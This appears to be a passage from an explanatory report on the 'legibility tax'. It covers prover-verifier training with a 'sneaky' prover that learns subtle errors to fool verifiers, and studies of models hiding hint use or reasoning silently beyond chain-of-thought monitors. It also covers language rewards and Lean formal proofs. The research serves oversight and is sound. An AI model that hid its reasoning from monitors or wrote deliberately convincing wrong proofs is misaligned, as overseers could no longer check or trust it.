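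But the model was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that its accuracy improved half as much. Kim and Lee put its accuracy at 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the correctness-only model, a legibility tax of 20 percentage points. Together these figures imply that the prover solved about 40 per cent of problems before this training.

The human results exclude problems for which a prover's sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round. The 45-second time limit also matters, because a long solution that is hard to judge in that time might be easy to judge in ten minutes.

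### Subtler mistakes and stronger verifiers

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to see. In an early solution to a problem about exam times, it added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. In a later solution about painting an apartment, it got nearly everything right but divided 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons of paint instead of three.

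For the problem about Shawna's father, one sneaky solution multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. A calculator would catch the first mistake but not the second, because the later solution's arithmetic is correct and only its reading of the problem is wrong.

People also seemed to catch fewer of the sneaky mistakes as training went on, but this result comes from a flawed pilot study. Ten contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, so they may have become tired or learned from earlier rounds. The main study, with 75 contractors, randomised who saw which solutions.

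To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers that had only the sneaky role, using three different rewards. Later verifiers generally took more training to fool. When the verifiers' original training used a hundredth as much computation as the prover's, the first verifier was vulnerable, but no attack fooled its successors within 8,000 training steps. When it used a thousandth as much, two of the three attacks still worked until round 4. The verifiers therefore became less brittle, at least against the attacks the researchers tried.

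Training became unstable when the verifier was too small. It went similarly with verifiers that had from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but with a verifier that had only a ten-thousandth, the prover produced nonsense. For example, one solution to the problem about Shawna's father began with a promise to define "useful notations" and concluded that somebody had paid 385 dollars.

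A verifier as large as the prover didn't work well either. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, while a prover the same size as its verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. They did not tune the training separately for each size, so they can't rule out that better settings would help.

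If the method does need a moderate gap, it may be difficult to keep using the same verifier as provers improve. The same could be true of human readers, whose abilities won't grow with the models.

The experiments did not test whether the prover became more or less brittle. All the training and testing used one set of fairly easy problems, and Kirchner and colleagues did not study how well the results carry over to other subjects. The method also needs problems with known answers, because training the verifier requires knowing which solutions are wrong. Some judgements, such as recognising a face, are hard to justify in words.

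### How much of the tax is unavoidable?

Kirchner and colleagues trace the idea of a legibility tax to Jan Leike, one of their co-authors. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) defines an *alignment tax* as any extra burden of aligning an AI system, whether worse performance, more development work or a later release. The legibility tax, a phrase Leike doesn't use there, is a performance tax.

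Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by how much extra computation the aligned model needs to catch up. If it always has to make two attempts and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. Suppose the legible prover solves each problem with probability 0.6, independently on each attempt. The chance that at least one of two attempts is right is then $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$, which beats the 80 per cent model. The tax would probably be higher in practice, because the system also has to recognise which attempt is right, and because real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems.

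Whether that cost is acceptable depends on how the AI is used. Leike argues that even a 10 per cent tax could be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch to a competitor. For AI systems that do safety research, he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold cost could sometimes be tolerable, because they don't have to compete in a market.

The 20-point gap may overstate how much accuracy a model must lose to be legible. The prover had no private space for rough work, so its chain of thought had to both find the answer and serve as the proof. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have limited its accuracy, and that a separate model could rewrite finished solutions instead. Kim and Lee also suspect that the lack of reasoning before the proof was a major cause of the lost accuracy.

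Some of the loss may also come from using one network for both roles. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because training for the sneaky role changed the same weights. The comparison model was also an extreme case. Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped its training earlier, when it was less accurate but more legible, although they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop.

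Kim and Lee trained a prover by a similar method and found an even larger loss of accuracy relative to training for correctness alone. They used Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier, again on grade-school mathematics. The prover solved 9.6 per cent of the problems before training, 57.0 per cent after training for correctness alone and 22.3 per cent after the prover-verifier game. The game produced about a quarter of the improvement that correctness training did, compared with half at OpenAI.

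This makes it less likely that the tax is specific to OpenAI's models, but it doesn't show how large the tax usually is. Kim and Lee ran the game for two rounds, as a baseline for their own method. Their verifier also had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, a much smaller gap than those that worked well for Kirchner and colleagues.

### Proving an answer to a fixed verifier

A learned verifier may have undiscovered weaknesses. In some areas of mathematics, people can instead write a verifier by hand and prove that it almost never accepts a wrong answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained "Self-Proving models" to satisfy such a verifier. They tested the models on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both.

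A greatest common divisor has a short proof. For 48 and 18, the answer is 6. A verifier can easily confirm that 6 divides both numbers, and it can also check the equation

$$3 \times 18 - 1 \times 48 = 6$$

Any number that divides both 48 and 18 must also divide 3 × 18 − 1 × 48, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The multipliers 3 and −1 take some work to find but only a few operations to check.

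Amit and colleagues trained a small network on proofs that the verifier had accepted and compared it with the same kind of network trained only to give the answer.

| Training | Right answers | Answers proved to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Learning to prove its answers lowered the network's accuracy by about one percentage point. Including intermediate steps in the training examples made a big difference to its proofs but not to its answers.

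The guarantee applies to each answer separately, so a user of the self-proving model can discard any answer that fails the check. An average accuracy of 99.8 per cent doesn't show which answers are wrong. The check also limits the harm from distribution shift. On unfamiliar numbers, the model might prove fewer of its answers, but the verifier would still reject wrong ones just as reliably.

Somebody has to write the verifier. This is easy for greatest common divisors, but nobody has an exact test for whether a solution in ordinary English is based on a correct reading of a word problem.

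### Letting the verifier ask questions

In the games so far that use a learned verifier, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds. One message is enough for problems whose answers have short proofs. In theory, a conversation can settle a class of problems that computer scientists believe is far larger.

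Hammond and Adam-Day also found that Anil and colleagues' theorem depends on restricting the players' strategies. Without those restrictions, the single-message game can have an equilibrium that isn't a reliable proof system, even when a reliable proof system exists. They restore the guarantee by allowing several rounds and training the players on their worst-case error instead of their average error. However, worst-case error is hard to minimise in practice, and their experiments did not use the more advanced training methods their theory suggests.

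In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs, meaning networks of points and links, have the same structure. The verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover can do this, the graphs probably match. With several rounds of questions, the verifier learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly. It didn't improve in the single-message game because it couldn't ask the prover questions.

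In a more realistic experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day had a verifier judge whether Python programs met a written specification. They took human solutions to programming problems and had a language model insert subtle bugs, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Asking questions made the verifier about 11 per cent more accurate than one trained alone.

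However, the verifier trained alone began by rejecting too many programs, and training made this worse because it kept only the examples that the verifier had judged correctly. When the researchers fixed this, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the effect on the interactive methods was small and mixed. Much of the interactive methods' original advantage may therefore have come from the training procedure rather than the conversation.

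The experiment also measured how well the verifier judged existing programs, not how many problems the prover could solve, so it doesn't show whether interaction reduces the legibility tax.

### Larger models and other rewards

Later work has used parts of this approach with stronger models. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 14 billion parameters to write reasoning that other models can follow. A "speaker" model writes a solution, and the system cuts it off after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its lines. Three "listener" models of similar size continue from each point. The speaker receives more reward the more often the listeners reach its answer.

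This reward makes the reasoning easy to follow but not checkable. The speaker earns as much for leading every listener to a wrong answer as to the right one, and the training has no sneaky role that would teach listeners to resist being misled.

The researchers also tested faithfulness by hinting that the user favoured a particular answer, much as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did, and counted how often a model that changed its answer attributed the change to the hint. The table gives Qwen3-14B's averages over four sets of reasoning problems.

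| Training | Accuracy | Changed answers that credit the hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Right answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Both in a single reward | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| Listener agreement, then right answers separately | 53.0% | 68.4% |

Training for listener agreement alone lowered accuracy by about 6 points compared with training for right answers alone. Combining both aims in a single reward reduced it by about 4 points and made the model no more open about using hints than training on answers alone did. Training for the two aims separately lowered accuracy by only 1 point and kept most of the gain in openness. With the other model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the separate method lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points.

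In the separate method, the second stage adjusted only how the model produced its final answer and did not directly train the written reasoning. The result supports the suspicion that some of the legibility tax in prover-verifier training comes from using one reward for two goals. But the evidence is indirect, because listener agreement is a much weaker requirement than soundness.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a larger system that alternates between improving a verifier of mathematical proofs and using it to train the model that writes them. A second layer of checking reduces how often the verifier reports faults that don't exist. With enough computation, the verifier can label new, difficult proofs without human help, which reduces the need for known answers. The system does well in competition mathematics. But because the verifier relies on heavy computation, a proof that passes it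 won't necessarily be legible to a reader with 45 seconds.

Among models that had no such training, the more accurate ones often produce reasoning that is less useful to weaker models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* examines about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from twelve open models and measures usefulness only on problems that all twelve solved. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness was −0.39. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate of the twelve but came eleventh for usefulness. There are clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the four most accurate models and came first for usefulness. The models also differ in size, data and training, so the correlation can't show that accuracy itself made their reasoning less useful.

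## Keeping the reasoning of large models readable

When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer, people could no longer follow its solutions to grade-school problems. Many large reasoning models are also rewarded for correct final answers. Suppose a model writes two solutions to the pencil problem that both end in "4", one in plain English and one in a mixture of English, Chinese and private abbreviations. Both earn the same reward, so training makes both ways of writing more likely.

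A model's reasoning is readable at first because the model learned from text that people wrote. Its wording can later drift as long as the answers stay right. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, for example, learned to write phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on the essay *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* argues that this is drift rather than efficient shorthand, because efficient shorthand would be unlikely to repeat the same word. The same discussion also compares such reasoning to private notes, which are useful to the writer but obscure to everyone else.

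The size of the legibility tax depends on why the model's wording is odd. If the wording is only drift, a developer can remove it with little loss of speed or accuracy. If it is a useful shorthand, requiring plain language will make the model slower or less accurate.

### DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language

R1-Zero, which learned from outcome rewards, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* traces this to the underlying model, which had learned mainly from text in those two languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then added a language-consistency reward:

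$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

DeepSeek adds this fraction to the other rewards. Its training method then compares several solutions to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from each solution's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that solution.

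The table works this out for four solutions to an English question, assuming that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

| Solution | Outcome reward | Advantage | Reward with language added | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all English | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Right, 60% English | 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong, all English | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, 60% English | 0 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.3 |

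With the language reward, training still encourages right answers in mixed language, but less than half as strongly as right answers in English. A wrong answer can never get a higher reward than a right one, whereas in Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier training, a right but unconvincing solution could get a lower reward than a wrong one.

The language reward matters most on easy questions. If every solution in a group is right, all get the same outcome reward, so their advantages depend only on language. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies tiny differences. If half the solutions are entirely in English and half are 98 per cent English, their advantages are 1 and −1, as large as those for right and wrong answers in the table. This might make training less effective at improving accuracy, although DeepSeek did not test that explanation.

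DeepSeek tested the language reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same starting examples as R1. The reward kept the model's language stable, while the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. Mathematics results were comparable either way, but coding results were slightly worse with the reward. DeepSeek plots these results but doesn't state the size of the loss. One training run of each kind on a small model isn't enough to establish how large the loss would be for R1.

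R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9. More readable reasoning evidently didn't prevent a high score, but R1 also had more training, which could have hidden a small loss in accuracy.

The language reward is a crude measure of legibility. It would give full marks to the o3 phrase about synergy and illusions, which consists entirely of English words, and nothing to a clear Chinese solution to an English question. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader test, in which a grader scores from 0 to 4 how well the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning. Gibberish and reasoning in another language both get 0, but confused reasoning that takes wrong paths can still score well if the reader can follow it.

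### Gibberish from a badly run copy

A 2025 paper by Jose, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, seemed to show that R1's reasoning was often much harder to read than a mixture of languages. Jose had R1 answer 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without the usual answer options. GPT-4o then scored the reasoning for illegibility.

R1 is an open model, so many companies run copies of it. Jose had tested a copy run by Targon. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test with a copy run by Novita.

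| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning scored 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Right answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly right answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The more legible copy was also more accurate. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible, 78 per cent of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48 per cent of Novita's. The most likely explanation is that Targon's set-up had damaged the model, making its reasoning less readable and less effective. Jose found this explanation convincing and conceded that the paper doesn't adequately support some of its claims. Jose also acknowledged that the grader had given poor scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow.

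They still disagree about whether unreadable passages help a model. Jose thinks other results in the paper show that models get some use out of the passages. That could be true even if the same model would do better with readable text. Deleting the unreadable passages can't show how large the legibility tax is, because it also removes whatever they contributed to the reasoning. A fair test would replace them with readable text that serves the same function.

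Jose came closer to such a test by sampling 100 answers to each of 100 questions and checking whether the more legible attempts were right more often. Overall, legibility and accuracy were barely correlated, though on many individual questions accuracy rose or fell with legibility. If the model depended on an unreadable shorthand, its more legible attempts should generally have done worse. The doubts about the grader weaken this evidence, but it gives no sign that more legible reasoning is much less accurate.

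### Reasoning that weaker models can continue

People and AI graders can disagree about whether a text is readable. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* avoids the question by testing what weaker models can do with the text. The weaker models were two small ones, with about 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. If $\mu(x)$ is their accuracy after reading the first $x$ per cent of a stronger model's reasoning, the main score, called *transfer utility*, is

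$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{50}\bigl(\mu(2) + \mu(4) + \dots + \mu(100)\bigr)$$

If the small models were right 30 per cent of the time throughout the first half of the text and 90 per cent throughout the second, the score would be 60 per cent. A model could raise its score by stating the answer at the start, so the researchers repeated the calculation without any passage in which the answer had already appeared. The ranking stayed much the same.

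The table ranks the study's twelve reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission puzzles. For length, a rank of 1 means the shortest reasoning.

| Transfer utility rank | Model | Accuracy | Length rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 |
| 2 | OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 |
| 4 | QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 |
| 5 | Qwen3-8B | 57% | 7 |
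| 6 | Qwen3-4B | 64% | 7 |
| 7 | Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 |
| 8 | Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 |
| 9 | gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 5 |
| 10 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 6 |
| 11 | gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 4 |
| 12 | Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 |

The correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it looks. The overall ranks in this table give a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with twelve models. That correlation becomes about +0.27 without OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which are accurate and concise, so the negative relation depends heavily on one family of models.

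The ranking follows reasoning length more closely. The six models with the longest reasoning take the first six places. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens, while Gemma-3-12B averaged 686. Longer reasoning leaves fewer gaps for a weak model to fill, so the drawback of this kind of legibility is partly extra computation rather than lower accuracy. But extra length can make reasoning harder for a person to read, and the researchers did not test human readers.

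The researchers did test whether weak models could catch mistakes. In one experiment, a larger model inserted a wrong result into a mathematics solution and carried it through to the end. A weak model then judged whether solutions were correct. When the reasoning came from models with high transfer utility, the weak model's error warnings were much more often correct (a correlation of 0.90). On the science questions, the correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because checking a scientific fact requires already knowing it.

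The ranking leaves out the leading commercial models, whose makers show outsiders only summaries of the reasoning. A summary may be readable even if the original reasoning isn't.

### Readable steps and the steps that matter

Even clear reasoning may poorly reflect how a model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives an example from a geometry problem. The model first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem set-up and would check again, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both look like ordinary self-checks, but the first had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent.

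To measure this, the researchers stopped the reasoning after each step and had the model continue 50 times from there. The importance of a step $a$ is the change in how often the model reaches its original answer $y$:

$$\text{importance}(a) = P(y \mid \text{text up to and including } a) - P(y \mid \text{text before } a)$$

They counted a step as consequential if it changed this probability by more than 0.1. With Qwen3-1.7B, fewer than 2 per cent of steps did. The researchers then trained other models as judges to find those steps from the text alone, and examined the 0.5 per cent of steps that each judge rated most important. For the better judges, 55 to 60 per cent of these steps were consequential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8 to 16 per cent were when it was right. Because the measurements were noisy, even an ideal judge would have scored below 100 per cent, though still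 far above 16 per cent.

One reason for the difference may be that a wrong answer often appears suddenly in the last step, where it is easy to spot. The insight that leads to a right answer may look like any other line. This is a problem for step rewards and for human readers, because both depend on judging a step by its text.

A step with a low score can still be necessary. In the pencil problem, a good model will almost always calculate that 7 boxes hold 84 pencils, so writing this step down barely changes its chance of success, but the answer may still depend on it.

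The same caution applies to responses that seemed likely to succeed from the start. With Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning mode on, 61 per cent of responses were at every step more likely than not to end in the right answer, compared with 24 per cent with it off. The researchers take this to mean the model had effectively solved those problems before it began to write. But each of the 50 continuations included further reasoning, so the result shows that the model succeeded reliably, not that it could have succeeded without writing.

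Adding a hint to the question, as Sivakumaran and colleagues did, gives more direct evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes two other studies, from 2023 and 2025, in which models often followed a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. A reader could understand every sentence of such reasoning without learning what decided the answer.

The researchers tried a similar hint with Qwen3-1.7B on 100 personal stories in which most people thought the author had behaved badly. The hint suggested that the author had done nothing wrong. The model agreed with that view 37 per cent of the time without the hint and 95 per cent with it. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58 to 15 per cent. With the hint, the model would usually have reached the same verdict whatever it wrote next. The experiment doesn't measure how often the model left the hint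 out of its reasoning, because some of these responses may have mentioned it openly.

### Solving problems without visible steps

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work that found that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. As of late 2026, the strongest models need it for fewer problems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models can solve without writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech) in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The models AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill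 and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

A separate test on a wider range of tasks gave a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the task length, measured by how long a person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time without a chain of thought. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

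The ability to reason without written steps seems to come with general improvement. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models are better at it when their *perplexity* is lower after the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8. Some changes to a network's design also improved reasoning without written steps. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the LessWrong author draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and notes reports that Astra is a looped transformer. Such a network passes its vectors through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes a word.

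Given these findings, the effect of requiring visible steps depends on whether the model can solve the problem silently. When it can't, it has to write something, and any loss in performance comes from keeping that text readable. DeepSeek's small loss in coding is the most direct estimate of this effect, though it covers only the choice of language. When the model can solve the problem silently, asking for steps need not lower its accuracy, but it takes more time and computation, and the steps may have little to do with how the model found the answer.

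To guarantee that the model relies on its steps, a developer would have to use a model that can't solve the problem silently. If better text prediction reliably improves silent reasoning, that could mean giving up some of the improvements that make new models more capable in general. The loss would be far larger than the one DeepSeek reported, and it would grow as models improve.

A less drastic option is to train the model to put more of its reasoning into the text. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They use *mutual information*, which is the amount by which reading the chain $C$ reduces uncertainty about the output $Y$:

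$$I(C; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before reading the chain, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading it. If a reader thought the answer to the pencil problem was equally likely to be "4" or "9", and the chain made the answer certain, the chain would supply one bit of information.

Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case because earlier training had compressed it. The reasoning became more informative in all three. It also became more relevant to the final answer in models that had not been degraded. However, the formula doesn't require an explanation, so a chain containing only "the answer is 4" would supply the same one bit as one that included the reasoning about the boxes and the pupils.

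## Solving first and writing the checkable proof afterwards

In OpenAI's prover-verifier training, the model had to find the answer and convince the verifier in the same text, which may be why the training reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee propose giving these two jobs to separate models. A *solver model* learns only to get the right answer, in any style. A *translator* then rewrites its solution so that a weaker model can check it.

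### A translator with two roles

The translator has to keep the solver model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. Kim and Lee call such a translator faithful, but "answer-preserving" is more accurate, because the translator could keep the answer and replace the whole argument.

Let $s$ be the solver model's solution, $\tau(s)$ its translation, and $v$ the verifier's score from 0 to 1. Kim and Lee want three conditions to hold:

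- **Answer preservation:** $\tau(s)$ has the same answer as $s$.
- **Completeness:** if the answer in $\tau(s)$ is right, then $v(\tau(s)) = 1$.
- **Soundness:** if any solution $z$ has a wrong answer, then $v(z) = 0$.

If the solver model solves 57 per cent of problems, the verifier should accept 57 per cent of the translations and reject the rest. The user can then treat each rejection as a warning that the answer is wrong.

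The training resembles the original game. In its answer-preserving role, the translator sees the problem and the solver model's solution. In its sneaky role, it also sees the correct answer, so it can argue for a different one without solving the problem first. Kim and Lee proved that all three conditions hold in a verifier-leading equilibrium.

Their proof has to cover a case that the original game didn't have. When the solver model is wrong, the answer-preserving translator has to argue for a wrong answer, just as the sneaky one does. In practice, Kim and Lee added a penalty for doing this convincingly. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and $V'$ is a version's verifier score after rescaling the four scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward is

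$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the answer doesn't fit the role, or } V' \le 0 \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the translator preserves a wrong answer} \\ V' & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table gives the rewards for four versions that all keep the solver model's answer.

| $V'$ | Reward if the answer is right | Reward if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
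| −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

The penalty is weaker than it looks. When the answer is wrong, the most convincing version loses 1.34, but the two least convincing versions lose 2. This always happens with four versions, because none can be more than about 1.73 standard deviations above the average. The reward discourages the translator from making a wrong answer as convincing as possible, but it still favours a fairly convincing version over an unconvincing one.

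### Books at the library

On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver model's solutions were correct 57.0 per cent of the time before translation and 56.9 per cent after, a difference of one problem. Ordinary prover-verifier training reached 22.3 per cent. By this measure, solving first and translating afterwards almost eliminated the legibility tax.

But the design almost guarantees that result. The translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, and the translator kept the answer 99.8 per cent of the time. It is much less certain that the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee didn't test them on people, but they published samples and observed that the translations became shorter and more structured.

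In one sample problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The trained solver model calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and answered 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator wrote down the 42 and the 126 and gave the answer as 168, but left out the addition. The sneaky translator wrote down the same two numbers and answered 126. Both solutions show the same steps, so a reader has to do the missing addition to find out which answer is right.

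The comparison with ordinary training is also uneven, because the translator had a complete solution to work from, while the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee name this as another possible cause of the gap. A fairer baseline would let the prover reason first and show the verifier only the finished proof. The models were also small and old: the solver model and translator were both based on Llama 2, from 2023.

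### How Lean checks each step

Mathematicians and AI companies now use the same order of work on far harder problems, with an exact verifier instead of a small neural network. *Lean* is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, with a program that checks them. This short proof shows that if two statements are both true, they are also true in the opposite order:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
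  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line introduces two arbitrary statements, p and q, and an assumption, h, that both are true. The goal comes after the last colon. The command `constructor` splits it into two smaller goals, q and then p. The third line proves q from the right half of the assumption, and the fourth proves p from the left half. Swapping the last two lines would make Lean reject the proof, because a proof of p is not a proof of q.

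*Thinking Machines*, a review of AI and mathematics by Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), describes this as a loop in which the user gives a command, and the system checks it and returns the remaining goals. The review also explains that translating ordinary proofs into Lean is laborious because even rigorous prose proofs leave out a great deal of logical detail, all of which Lean needs.

When Lean accepts a proof that adds no axioms and contains no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing argument, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms. But Lean can itself have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that let a bogus proof pass as checked.

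The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* emphasises that Lean can't guarantee that the theorem means what the mathematician intended. Suppose the school with 84 pencils tries to give 5 to each of 20 pupils, which leaves it 16 pencils short. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so Lean accepts `7 * 12 - 20 * 5 = 0` as a theorem. Someone who reads the minus sign in the usual way would wrongly conclude from this valid proof that the school has exactly enough pencils.

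Still, Lean greatly reduces what people have to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of Claude agents translated a known proof of the theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, the only line of Lean that people wrote was the statement of the theorem. A program then confirmed that this line matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main public library. Someone who doubts the result can examine that line and the definitions behind it, and let Lean check the rest.

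### A proof one day and a Lean version the next

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. They put the proof into Lean the next day. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

The mathematician Christopher Sogge posed the conjecture in 1991. Roughly, it states that waves can focus very strongly, but only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than at its peak. Human mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, OpenAI's proof covers every dimension, and its key idea is a newly constructed auxiliary equation.

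The Lean version came after the discovery, so having to write in Lean didn't restrict the search for the proof. Translation took extra computation but didn't reduce accuracy. Lean would have rejected a translated proof with a gap, whereas Kim and Lee's verifier might have missed the gap. But the statement is harder to inspect than Fermat's, because it depends on definitions of waves and how to measure their size rather than just whole numbers and powers.

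OpenAI had worked in the same order on earlier problems. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that a model first found the solutions, people then used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model wrote the Lean versions last.

Not every solution has been turned into a checkable proof. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of them. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

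Translation can also uncover errors in proofs that people already accept. The company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers in the process.

### AlphaProof's search inside Lean

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked in Lean from the start. According to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it combines a language model with AlphaZero, which had earlier taught itself chess and Go. AlphaProof proposes proof steps, and Lean checks them. Training on each verified proof then helps the system with harder problems.

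To get enough practice problems, the company had another model translate about a million from ordinary language into Lean. Mistranslations probably did little harm in practice problems, because AlphaProof could still prove or disprove the altered problem and Lean could still check the result. People translated the Olympiad questions by hand, because a mistranslation there would have meant solving the wrong problem.

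AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

AlphaProof didn't answer the two combinatorics problems, but it gave no wrong proof of them either. This resembles LINC's pattern of fewer answers and fewer errors. Lean checks every step during the search, so a mistake can't spread through the rest of the argument. But AlphaProof can't use an idea in the search until it can express it in Lean.

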